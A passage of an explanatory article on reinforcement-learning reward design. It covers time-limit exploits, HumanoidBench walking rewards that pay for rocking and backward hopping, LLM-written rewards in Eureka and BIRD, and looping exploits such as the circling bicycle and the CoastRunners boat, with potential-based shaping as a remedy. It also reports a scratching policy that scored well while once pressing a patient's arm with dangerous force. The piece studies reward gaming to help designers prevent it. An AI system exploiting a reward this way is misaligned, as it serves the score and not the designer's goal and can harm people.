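Some environments don't use early termination. The DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used collection, has its own Hopper. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares it with the Hopper in Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. The Control Suite version gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A robot that has fallen over gets nothing, but the episode continues. A 50-step dive can therefore earn at most 50 of a possible 1,000 points, however fast it is. Capping the reward doesn't ensure a sensible gait, though; humanoids on a later benchmark, HumanoidBench, for example, scored well on a walking test by hopping and rocking.

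Voelcker and colleagues also removed early termination from Gym's Hopper and retrained three algorithms. One did poorly without it, but the other two got similar returns to before. A fourth algorithm, which learns a variety of "skills" without any reward, had produced moving skills in its original tests with early termination. On the DeepMind Hopper, which has no early termination, the robot instead moved straight into a contorted position and stayed there. The algorithm had apparently learned to move in the original tests only because the robot needed to avoid falling.

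### A leap just before the time limit

A time limit also ends the episode, and an agent can learn to exploit the limit if its input includes the time remaining. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) added this input in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. On Hopper, with episodes of 300 steps (2.4 seconds), their agents learned to hop normally and then throw themselves forward just before the end, which the paper calls a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

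In the invented Hopper example from before, hopping for the last 50 steps earns 150 points and diving earns 200. The fall comes after the last reward, so it doesn't reduce the score. Diving earlier would lose points from hopping without gaining more from the dive. The dive adds 50 points to a total of 900 in a 300-step episode or 3,000 in a 1,000-step episode, so lengthening the episode makes the gain smaller relative to the total but doesn't remove it.

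Agents without the extra input did not learn the leap. They can't time it, because a given posture produces the same input at step 10 and step 290. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent can stay put for 0 points or jump for 1 point, after which it loses 1 point at every later step. An agent given the time as input waits until the last step and jumps, whereas the best feasible policy without that input is never to jump.

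However, hiding the clock isn't a good way to prevent the leap. Agents without it often learned less well, and their training frequently became unstable when there was no discounting. On Hopper, some ended up staying in place and collecting the upright bonus.

Whether the leap is a fault depends on the task. In a race over exactly 300 steps, it is right for the same reason that sprinters lean into the finish line. It is a fault if the designer wanted a robot that can keep hopping, and set a time limit only to include many fresh starts in training.

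### Counting what comes after the cut-off

For tasks that are meant to continue, Pardo and colleagues leave the time limit in place and change how the learner treats it. Many algorithms keep an estimate of each state's value, meaning the return the agent can expect from there onwards. After every step, they move the estimate for the old state towards a target:

- reward, if the episode has truly ended
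- reward + γ × (estimated value of the new state), otherwise

Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. It is a mistake to treat a time limit as a true ending. A Hopper that earns 3 points per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a value of 3/(1 − 0.99), or 300, if it can hop indefinitely. When it reaches the time limit, the correct target is 3 + 0.99 × 300, which is again 300. Code that treats the limit as an ending uses a target of 3. An agent that can't observe how much time is left then gets a target of 300 on most steps and 3 on a few, for what looks like the same state, and learns a value in between.

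The correction also removes the reason to leap. With 50 steps left, the discounted figures are as follows.

| Choice | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hopping | 118 | 182 | 300 |
| Leap | 158 | 0 | 158 |

Leaping is better if the learner counts only the first column, but the leap loses nearly half the return when the learner also counts the second, because it leaves the robot about to fall.

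In Pardo and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with this correction on episodes of only 200 or 300 steps (the paper gives both figures) learned to hop for at least a million steps, more than two hours of simulated time. They clearly outperformed agents trained without it, including some trained on full 1,000-step episodes. The method relies on good value estimates, and an agent that only sees the first few seconds of a run may estimate the value of later states poorly. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to reduce this problem.

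Reda and colleagues later found that the same correction greatly improved results with a different algorithm, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often. The correction was still easy to miss. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post explaining a change to the software, reports that only one of the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, handled time limits correctly in July 2022.

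Gym used to send a single "done" signal for every kind of episode ending. It now sends two, "terminated" for a true ending and "truncated" for a cut-off from outside the task. When a fixed length is part of the task, the post advises treating the limit as a true ending and showing the agent the time.

The designer still has to decide which endings to treat as final, with no value counted beyond them. Counting the value beyond a time limit stops the robot from leaping at the end. But in Farrahi and Mahmood's experiment, repeated diving was rewarding because the value beyond a fall was counted and the simulator stood the robot back up without penalty.

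## Humanoids that scored well on a walking test by hopping and rocking

People wrote the rewards for Hopper and the other simulated walkers by hand, usually after much trial and error. Many researchers now use large language models to write rewards. Much of this work builds on *Eureka* (2023), in which a language model reads a task description and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy scored best on the task. The model then gets a summary of how each reward term changed during training and writes the next batch.

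A person can also comment on the results. In one exchange about a simulated humanoid, the language model added a reward for alternating the legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The person replied that the robot now did a "duck walk", so the model increased the reward for an upright torso and suggested adding one for height. The legs alternate over a whole stride, but the reward program mostly used the robot's current state, from which it is hard to distinguish a stride from legs held apart.

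In this loop, each policy trains on a reward that the language model wrote, and the search then uses a separate task score to select the best policy. If bad behaviour can earn a high task score, the search may select it even though no policy was trained directly on that score.

### Comparing six methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six published methods of this kind, including Eureka. The researchers built a shared framework, BIRD, so that the methods differed only in design, not in incidental details of the code. The comparison covered 21 tasks from four suites: ten for a robot arm, five standard MuJoCo tasks (including Hopper), four in which a robot helps a person, and two for a humanoid. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic language model, wrote every reward. Each search ran for five rounds of eight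 rewards and trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained only four.

The environment's developers also wrote a reference reward for each task. The language model never saw the code for this reward. On the humanoid tasks, four of the methods used the reference reward to choose which policy to keep, and a fifth, RDA, used a language model's ratings of images from each run. CARD was not tested on the humanoid tasks.

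Two of the authors then rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated every clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected).

### Nine high scores and no natural gaits

The clips included 67 policies for the two humanoid tasks, HumanoidBench's walk and crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In the examples BIRD's researchers show, the robots thrash about frantically.

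Nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of their 73 ratings of humanoid clips. Almost any nine clips would have looked unnatural to them. The result still suggests that a high reward did not indicate a good gait. Even the raters' scores for task completion had a correlation of only 0.26 with the reference reward for the humanoids, compared with 0.78 for the arm tasks.

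There were only two raters, and both knew what the study was for. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But they reported high confidence in every naturalness rating of the humanoids, and most people would probably agree that a thrashing robot isn't walking normally. A bigger worry is that both tasks come from one benchmark, so the result may not apply to other humanoid rewards.

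*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two methods on a different set of humanoid tasks. On stairs, the method with the higher return produced far less natural movement, which the paper calls reward hacking.

Each of BIRD's nine humanoid policies trained for a million steps, which may not be enough to find a good gait under any reward. To check whether the learner was at fault, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies. Because a script involves no training, its score can't be the result of poor exploration or a local optimum, so the reward itself must give high scores to hopping backwards and rocking.

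### What the walking reward measures

Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, set 27 tasks, mostly for a simulated Unitree H1, a full-size commercial robot. In the walk task, it should move forwards at about 1 m/s without falling. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, and ends early only if the pelvis drops below 20 cm. The reward at each step is

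height × upright × effort × speed

The four factors work as follows:

- Height is 1 if the head is at least 1.65 m off the ground, and falls as the head sinks.
- Upright is 1 if the torso is within about 26 degrees of vertical.
- Effort falls from 1 towards 0.8 as the robot uses its motors harder.
- Speed rises from 0 to 1 as forward speed rises from 0 to 1 m/s, and stays at 1 above that.

The maximum return is therefore 1,000, and a return of 700 counts as success. Thrashing reduces the reward by at most a fifth, because the effort factor never falls below 0.8. None of the factors depends directly on what the feet are doing or which way the robot faces.

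Sferrazza and colleagues describe forward speed in two ways, as speed in a fixed direction in the world and as speed in the direction the robot's body faces. A robot that hops backwards along the course gets credit for speed only under the first definition. The scripted hopper's high score suggests that the released code uses that definition.

### How rocking earns a speed reward

Speeds normally add up to net distance, so a robot that rocks in place should earn nothing. In HumanoidBench, however, the speed factor can't go below 0, so the robot earns reward while it moves forwards and loses none while it moves back.

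Suppose an idealised robot keeps perfect posture and moves at 1 m/s, reversing direction every 0.2 seconds, so that it travels 20 cm each way. The speed factor is 1 for half the steps and 0 for the rest, so the robot averages 0.5 per step and earns 500 in an episode with no net movement.

The released code may differ from the published formula. If it scores speed as (1 + 5m)/6, where m is the speed factor above, a forward step earns 1 and a backward step earns 1/6. The average step then earns about 0.58, which gives a return of 583. These figures are calculated for an invented robot, and BIRD's researchers do not break down how their own script earned its reward.

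The offset would help to explain their result. In the human study, they divided each humanoid's return by 700, so "75% of the reference reward" presumably means a return of at least 525. The idealised robot exceeds 525 with the offset but falls just short without it.

A real body can't reverse instantly. If its speed follows a sine wave, it needs a peak of about 2.3 m/s to reach 525, even with the offset. But a robot can earn more by rocking unevenly. If it moves forwards at 1 m/s and back at 2 m/s, it spends two-thirds of its time moving forwards and earns 667 under the published formula and 722 with the offset, which would count as successful walking.

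Small changes to the code can make rocking more or less rewarding. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, from a separate robot simulator, averages a similar walking reward with a constant 1. A robot with good posture then earns 0.5 per step for standing still and 0.75 for rocking evenly back and forth. A disabled version in the same file measures speed in any horizontal direction, so the robot would earn the full speed reward both while rocking forward and while rocking backward.

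### Crawling without moving

In the crawl task, the robot should move through a tunnel at about 1 m/s. Sferrazza and colleagues give the reward inside the tunnel as a sum:

0.1 × effort + 0.25 × height + 0.25 × orientation + 0.4 × speed

With this formula, a robot that holds the right pose without moving can earn 0.6 per step, or 600 in an episode. Rocking at 1 m/s is enough to raise that to 800. A sum rewards posture by itself, but the walk task multiplies the factors, so a robot with good posture gets no reward without speed unless the code adds an offset.

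BIRD describes the crawl reward as a product, so the code it used may differ here too. If the reward is a product, standing still in the tunnel earns little or nothing, and rocking earns about as much as in the walk task.

### Would a better learner fix it?

A humanoid that walks steadily at 1 m/s can earn close to 1,000 in the walk task, well above what rocking earns, so a good enough learner trained on this reward should stop rocking. But a score of 525, or even 700, doesn't show that the robot walks.

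Hopping backwards is a more serious problem. At 1 m/s it can also earn close to 1,000, so the agent gains almost nothing by walking instead. A better learner might just hop more reliably.

Some recent scores are too high to have come from rocking. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added guidance from videos to the reward and reached an average return of 927 on walk. The idealised robot would have to move back at more than 10 m/s to earn that by rocking. The trained robots must therefore have spent nearly all their time moving forwards, although we can't tell from the score alone whether they walked or hopped.

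### Looking only a third of a second ahead

In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) found unrealistic behaviour under HumanoidBench's reward without training a policy. They used model predictive control, in which a planner simulates possible movements a short way into the future, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then plans again.

On the walk task, they first ran the planner for two seconds, and it earned a fairly high reward. When they extended the test, the median reward fell almost to zero. (They treat two seconds as the benchmark's normal episode length. This matches 1,000 of the simulator's 0.002-second physics steps, whereas 1,000 control steps take 20 seconds.)

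The planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead, so a movement could score well even if it would make the robot fall half a second later. A low discount factor causes much the same problem. Looking further ahead would have been slow, since planning eight seconds of walking already took about 25 minutes on a laptop.

Meser and colleagues kept the planner but added terms to its objective for the height of the head, the height of the pelvis above the feet, the speed of the centre of mass, balance, closeness to a standard posture, the direction the robot faced, and the size of the motor commands. The robot then earned close to the maximum HumanoidBench reward throughout the longer test.

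All of these terms measure the robot's behaviour at a single moment. They can still encourage sustained walking because a robot that is balanced now is more likely to be upright a second later, which is beyond the planning horizon. The direction term should also discourage hopping backwards. Meser and colleagues added the terms as a set, so their results don't show which ones were needed.

### Scoring the average speed instead

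BIRD compares methods on the walk task using its own score instead of the reference reward. The score is the robot's mean forward speed over the episode as a fraction of 1 m/s, limited to between 0 and 1. Because the speeds are averaged before the limit applies, forward and backward movements cancel. If each step's speed were limited first, rocking would earn reward again.

The table compares scores for six invented behaviours in a 20-second episode, assuming perfect posture, no penalty for effort, and speed measured along a fixed direction in the world.

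| Behaviour | Published reward, per step | Reward with offset, per step | Mean-speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at 1 m/s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hop at 1 m/s, facing backwards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rock at 1 m/s both ways | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Rock forwards at 1 m/s, back at 2 m/s | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Run at 5 m/s for 4 s, then stand still | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |

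Both kinds of rocking score poorly on the mean, but a short sprint gets full marks. The reward at each step mostly corrects this, because going faster than 1 m/s earns nothing extra. A designer could penalise both rocking and sprinting by using the lower of the two scores. Neither score penalises the backward hop, since neither depends on the direction the robot faces. Even with a term for direction, a robot that hopped while facing forwards would get full marks.

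The BIRD paper used mean speed only to report results. Within each search, Eureka and the three other methods that relied on the reference reward still chose policies by that reward, so rocking could help a policy get chosen.

A score for a whole episode can also hide a brief but important event. In one of BIRD's assistance tasks, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the reference reward but once pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object and enough to cause severe pain. The episode had 1,000 steps, so one dangerous step could easily have little effect on the total. For this task, a designer would want to limit the peak force.

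### Asking a model to watch the video

People can see at once that a thrashing robot isn't walking properly, so another option is to have a language model judge video of the robot. RDA chooses between policies this way. In BIRD's version, Claude Opus 5 looks at 20 evenly spaced frames from each run and rates how well the robot completed the task.

For low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the humans' were. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. The larger error is a problem for a search, which has to distinguish good policies from very good ones as it improves.

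Some of that apparent error could come from correct ratings. For the humanoid clips, the benchmark score was the reference reward, so a model that rated a rocking robot low would have counted as wrong. But the comparison pools all four suites, and only nine of the humanoid policies had high scores, so this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The model also sees too little of the movement. In a 20-second walk, 20 frames are about a second apart, and the idealised robot could rock back and forth more than twice between one frame and the next. The frames might show that it had made no progress, but they would show little about its gait or exact speed. BIRD's researchers recommend giving the model measurements such as speed when the task depends on them. ERA-U, one of the two new methods they built, gives the model data on the robot's state as well as images. It beat RDA overall,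 but still did not consistently produce humanoids that completed the tasks and moved naturally.

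## Agents that repeated a rewarded event without making progress

HumanoidBench rewarded the humanoid that rocked in place because it gave credit for forward steps and no penalty for backward ones. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had the same problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. Agents controlling a soccer player and a racing boat also learned to repeat rewarded loops. Potential-based shaping, introduced in 1999, removes the incentive for the first two loops but not for the boat's.

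### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent that steers mostly at random will rarely reach a distant goal, so it helps to reward it for heading toward the goal. Their first reward function did so but didn't penalize the agent for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

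Other accounts give different details. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describe the extra reward as one for balancing, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) puts the circles near the goal. The first difference matters more, because a reward for balancing would be a bonus for staying upright, like Hopper's, and a penalty for moving away from the goal would not fix the problem.

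Suppose the reward is 1 point per metre and the bicycle starts 100 m from the goal.

| Movement | Only approach counts | Retreat costs as much as approach earns |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 m to 90 m | +10 | +10 |
| From 90 m back to 100 m | 0 | −10 |
| One full loop | +10 | 0 |
| Straight to the goal | +100 | +100 |

If only movement toward the goal counts, the agent has earned more by the end of its eleventh loop than it would by riding straight there. In Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, the same kind of bicycle covers 2.8 km in 1,000 seconds, or 2.8 m/s. At that speed, 11 loops take about 79 seconds.

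A bonus for reaching the goal only delays the point at which looping earns more than reaching the goal. With a bonus of 1,000, the bicycle gets to that point after 111 loops, or about 13 minutes. A time penalty can also be too small to prevent the problem. In Klassen's example, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains an extra 3 for a step towards the goal, so a step forward and a step back together still earn 1 point. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent can earn more by going back and forth than by collecting the 100 points at the goal.

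A bicycle circling far from the goal approaches it for half of each lap and earns, on average, about 32% as much reward per second as one riding straight there. Circling can earn more in total only because it can continue after the straight ride ends, and discounting reduces the value of those later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Randløv used for the balancing task, circling would be the better policy only if the goal were less than about 38 steps away, even with no bonus for arriving. If the factor was similar in the goal task, the agent may have been stuck in a worse policy, in addition to having a flawed reward. It could already stay upright in a steady turn, and every lap earned it more reward.

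### A soccer player that vibrated against the ball

The example of the soccer-playing robot comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced potential-based shaping. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* recounts that the robot received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

If a goal is worth 1 point and a touch 0.01, a player that taps the ball five times a second earns 3 points a minute, as much as it would by scoring three goals. Cutting the touch reward to 0.001 reduces this to 0.3 points a minute, equivalent to a goal every 200 seconds, which may still be more than a beginner can score. Cutting the reward until it no longer distracts the agent may leave it too small to guide learning.

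Even a very small reward can dominate an agent's behaviour if the agent can collect it repeatedly. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), game developers trained agents to play a sport on roller skates, with 2 points for scoring and smaller rewards for passing checkpoints. To encourage more skating on the walls, they added a reward of up to 0.003 per step for the ball carrier, depending on how high it was on the wall. The agents stopped playing and skated on the walls. At the maximum reward, 667 steps of skating earn as much as scoring once, and skating is presumably much easier to learn.

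An agent can also get stuck on small rewards when scoring goals would earn more. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a simulated striker that received small rewards for moving to the ball and dribbling. It ended up standing on the ball and averaged 1.7 goals. Another agent, which had to keep its reward above a set threshold, averaged 74 goals and earned more reward, so the striker was at a local optimum. The vibrating player in the invented example may instead have found the best policy available to it.

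### Charging for the way back

Ng and colleagues' remedy starts by giving every state s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. At each step, the agent receives the base reward (the reward it would have had anyway) plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it and γ is the discount factor. For the bicycle, Φ could be the number of metres it has gained on the goal since the start. For the soccer player, Φ could be 0.01 while it touches the ball and 0 otherwise. Making contact then earns 0.0099 if γ is 0.99, and breaking contact costs 0.01. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.0099 as well and vibrating earns nothing.

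The same cancellation happens along any path. Over T steps, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only the first and last remain (a telescoping sum). If γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded (its size never exceeds some fixed number), the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Over an endless run the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

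The next table shows this for a bicycle that covers 10 m per step, with γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0 at the start.

| Behaviour | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still at the start | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Loop between 100 m and 90 m | 9.9, −10, 9.9, −10, … | 0 |
| Ride to the goal and wait there | 9.9, 9.8, …, 9.0, then −1 at every step | 0 |

The bicycle receives a small negative shaping reward for each step it waits at the goal, because γΦ(s′) is slightly less than Φ(s) when the state stays the same. These penalties eventually cancel all the shaping reward it received on the way. Shaping of this kind rewards an agent early for moving towards a good state, but in the long run it adds no reason to stay there, so that reason has to come from the base reward.

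A loop can still have a positive total. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, each loop in the table earns 1.99 points, but so does standing still at the start for the same two steps, and every behaviour totals 100 over an endless run. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes the general point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping may produce positive rewards along a loop, but an agent can't raise its return by looping.

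### Why the best policy stays the same

Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the base reward, E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Klassen's slides set out the proof. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

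Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other extra reward depending only on the transition makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is also harmless. But the converse applies only when the designer assumes nothing about the environment. On a one-way track, for instance, a reward for approach alone would be safe, because the bicycle couldn't go back and earn it twice.

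Bahrpeyma warns that the converse does not rule out every other kind of shaping. One alternative, Generalized Reward Matching, gives the agent bonuses for exploring but subtracts them all by the end of the episode. The subtractions can depend on the whole history, not just the latest transition.

Designers still make the mistake seen in the bicycle example. *OVRL-V2* (2023) trained an agent to navigate to a goal using a reward from earlier work, which included a term for turning to face the goal when the agent was near it. The agent entered the circle around the goal facing away, turned towards the goal for the reward, left the circle, turned round where turning was not penalised, and went back in. A potential-based version of the reward would have subtracted whatever the agent had gained by turning inside the circle when it left.

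### What is left over when an episode ends

If an episode ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes and depends on where the agent finished. For example, the bicycle task could have no discounting, a potential of 100 at the goal and a base reward of 10 for reaching it. One policy reaches the goal 30% of the time and otherwise falls over at the start. Another always rides to within 10 m of the goal and falls.

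| Policy | Base reward | With leftover potential | With final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal 30% of the time | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| Always falls 10 m short | 0 | 90 | 0 |

The leftover potential reverses the ranking. Setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end corrects this, a fix that several papers credit to Grześ (2017). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition normally subtracts the potential added by the one before it, so the potential added by an episode's final transition is never subtracted.

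The correction removes some guidance. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the base reward is zero except at the goal, every run that misses the goal has the same return under the correction, however close it came. Its method keeps the final potentials to speed up learning, even though this may change the best policy.

The correction also penalises the last step, even when that step is the right one. A bicycle that reaches the goal from 10 m away gains 10 points of base reward but loses its potential of 90, so the step scores −80. The return is correct, but a learner may take a while to discover that the step is worth taking. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) avoids this by keeping the potential below 0.9 when the goal is worth 1.

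This correction isn't needed when a time limit interrupts a continuing task, provided the learner bootstraps from the last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend. The estimated value of that state already has its potential subtracted, which cancels the leftover potential.

### A boat with the wrong base reward

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that it reflected this aim.

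The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored about 20% more on average than human players. OpenAI says that no boat could score as much by completing the course normally.

This can happen without extreme numbers. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, a circuit of the lagoon hits three targets in 5 seconds, and a boat that races properly hits 50 targets by the finish. Circling earns 6 points a second, so it passes the racer's 500 points after about 83 seconds.

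The boat's base reward was the game score, and nobody had added a shaping reward, although *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* lists the boat alongside the bicycle and the soccer player as an example of shaping gone wrong. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping preserves whatever policy is optimal under the base reward. Circling would therefore still be the best policy if a designer added a potential for distance along the course.

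Using the score as a potential wouldn't help much either. A bicycle that completes a loop returns to the same distance from the goal, so its potential returns to the same value, but the boat's running score rises by 30 points with each circuit. Only the correction at the end of the race would cancel those points, and it would cancel the racer's points too.

The designer has to change the base reward, for example to 1 for finishing, with discounting to encourage speed. Distance along the course would then be a sensible potential. If the race has several laps, the state must include the number of laps completed, or the potential would drop by a whole lap each time the agent crossed the start line.

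OpenAI suggested other remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, and training on many similar games so that the agent could infer the usual goal of a race. It thought a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough, and a person could have seen from a few seconds of video that the boat wasn't racing.

### Rewarding progress at each step

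A progress reward is the distance to the goal before a step minus the distance after it. This is F with γ set to 1 and the potential set to minus the distance. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the net progress over the run. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) uses movement progress as the task reward for walking robots and a helicopter in Isaac Gym, a robot simulator.

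In practice the agent usually still discounts its rewards, so the two discount factors don't match and the sum no longer telescopes completely. Rearranging the terms gives the discounted total over an endless run as

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)·(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

Apart from the fixed first term, this is the return the agent would get if it received a small fraction of the potential at every step (1% when γ = 0.99). The bicycle that loops between 100 m and 90 m now earns 5.0 in total, one that rides to 90 m and stops earns 10, and one that rides to the goal and stays there earns 95.6. Looping is no longer worthless, but it earns half as much as stopping at 90 m.

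A progress reward therefore becomes a weak reward for being near the goal and staying there. This can change the best policy if the base reward is for something else, but it encourages the intended behaviour when the designer wants the agent to reach the goal and remain there.

### Shaping a humanoid's posture

Most of the early evidence for potential-based shaping came from small problems such as grid worlds. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulated MIT Humanoid, which had to run at a commanded speed and turn at a commanded rate. They compared a base reward alone with two versions that added terms for an upright torso, body height and leg posture. The direct version rewarded good posture at every time step. The potential-based version rewarded improvements in posture and penalised any worsening.

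Each version ran ten times. Potential-based shaping led to slightly higher base rewards slightly sooner. Its results also varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the base reward alone.

The two kinds of terms differed more when Jeon and colleagues multiplied the weight of each posture term by factors from 0.1 to 10. Performance changed much less with potential-based terms than with direct ones. When they raised the weights of the direct terms, the robot ran less well in order to hold its posture, especially with the term for an upright torso, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the normal weights, the direct height term held the body at an average height of 0.596 m, close to its target of 0.60 m. With the potential-based terms, the robot ran with its body at 0.639 m.

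The theory predicts some of this tolerance, but Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term because training was unstable with the usual discount, and they acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee. Their agent's own discount factor was 0.99, so by the formula above, each potential-based term had about the same long-run effect as a direct term with 1% of its weight. At ten times its normal weight of 1, the potential-based torso term had about the same effect as a direct term with a weight of 0.1, while the direct torso term's normal weight was 5. The potential-based terms may have been easier to tune partly because they were weaker. A comparison with equally weak direct terms would help to separate this explanation from the one the theory gives.

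### When shaping slows learning

The theorem describes the best policy, which a learner may never reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, during learning, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting each Q-value higher by Φ(s), for a learner that keeps a table of Q-values. A learner with the added rewards and one with the higher starting values make identical updates and, with the usual methods of exploring, choose actions with identical probabilities.

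A good potential therefore helps the learner from the start. The ideal potential is the best return available from each state, because the learner would then begin with correct estimates. A poor potential gives it wrong estimates, which can take a long time to correct. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

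Newer tests give mixed results. Lee and colleagues compared several methods on 29 simulated robot tasks and found that potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. They then asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's own expert-written reward. Policies trained directly on the students' rewards scored 0.44, while those trained with the same rewards as potentials scored 0.00.

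Lee and colleagues conclude that the guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the scores don't quite show that, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. If the task reward is 1 for an open cabinet and 0 otherwise, a learner that never opens it can score 0.00 even if the theorem is correct. The result should still disappoint a designer who hoped that shaping would make the cabinet easier to open. Lee and colleagues' own method scored 0.94. It trains on the students' rewards but requires the agent to do at least as well on the task as a policy trained on those rewards alone.

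Müller and Kudenko had more success with robot arms that open doors and drawers, press buttons and operate kitchen appliances. They trained a model to score how close each scene was to the goal and used the score either directly as an extra reward or as a potential. Using it directly interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison, but with the score as a potential, agents did better on all five than with the task reward alone. In a separate door test, they trained the model on labels that were all wrong, so it scored scenes higher when they were further from the goal. The agents started slowly but still learned to open the door.

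The two groups used different learning algorithms and different potentials. Müller and Kudenko's potential could never outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. Lee and colleagues used each reward as a potential without rescaling it, and two of the students' rewards had a sign error that favoured moving away from the cabinet. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

A potential can do harm even when a designer derives it carefully from the task. *RECREG* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, used an automaton to track the agent's progress and set each potential from the number of stages remaining. With this shaping, one learner settled on a suboptimal policy, and another learned to stay as safe as possible but earned no reward. Shaping based on completed cycles of the task improved both learners.

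## Legged robots rewarded by the stride or the journey

Researchers now usually train walking robots to follow a speed commanded by an operator or route planner, rather than to run as fast as they can like Hopper. The usual reward still measures a single instant. It gives a high score to a robot that steadily falls behind and a moderate one to a robot that doesn't move. Some designers therefore add or substitute terms that cover a whole step, gait cycle or trip.

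### Matching a speed at every instant

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained simulated four-legged robots, 4,096 at a time, in under 20 minutes. The main reward term at each step was

exp(−(c − v)²/0.25)

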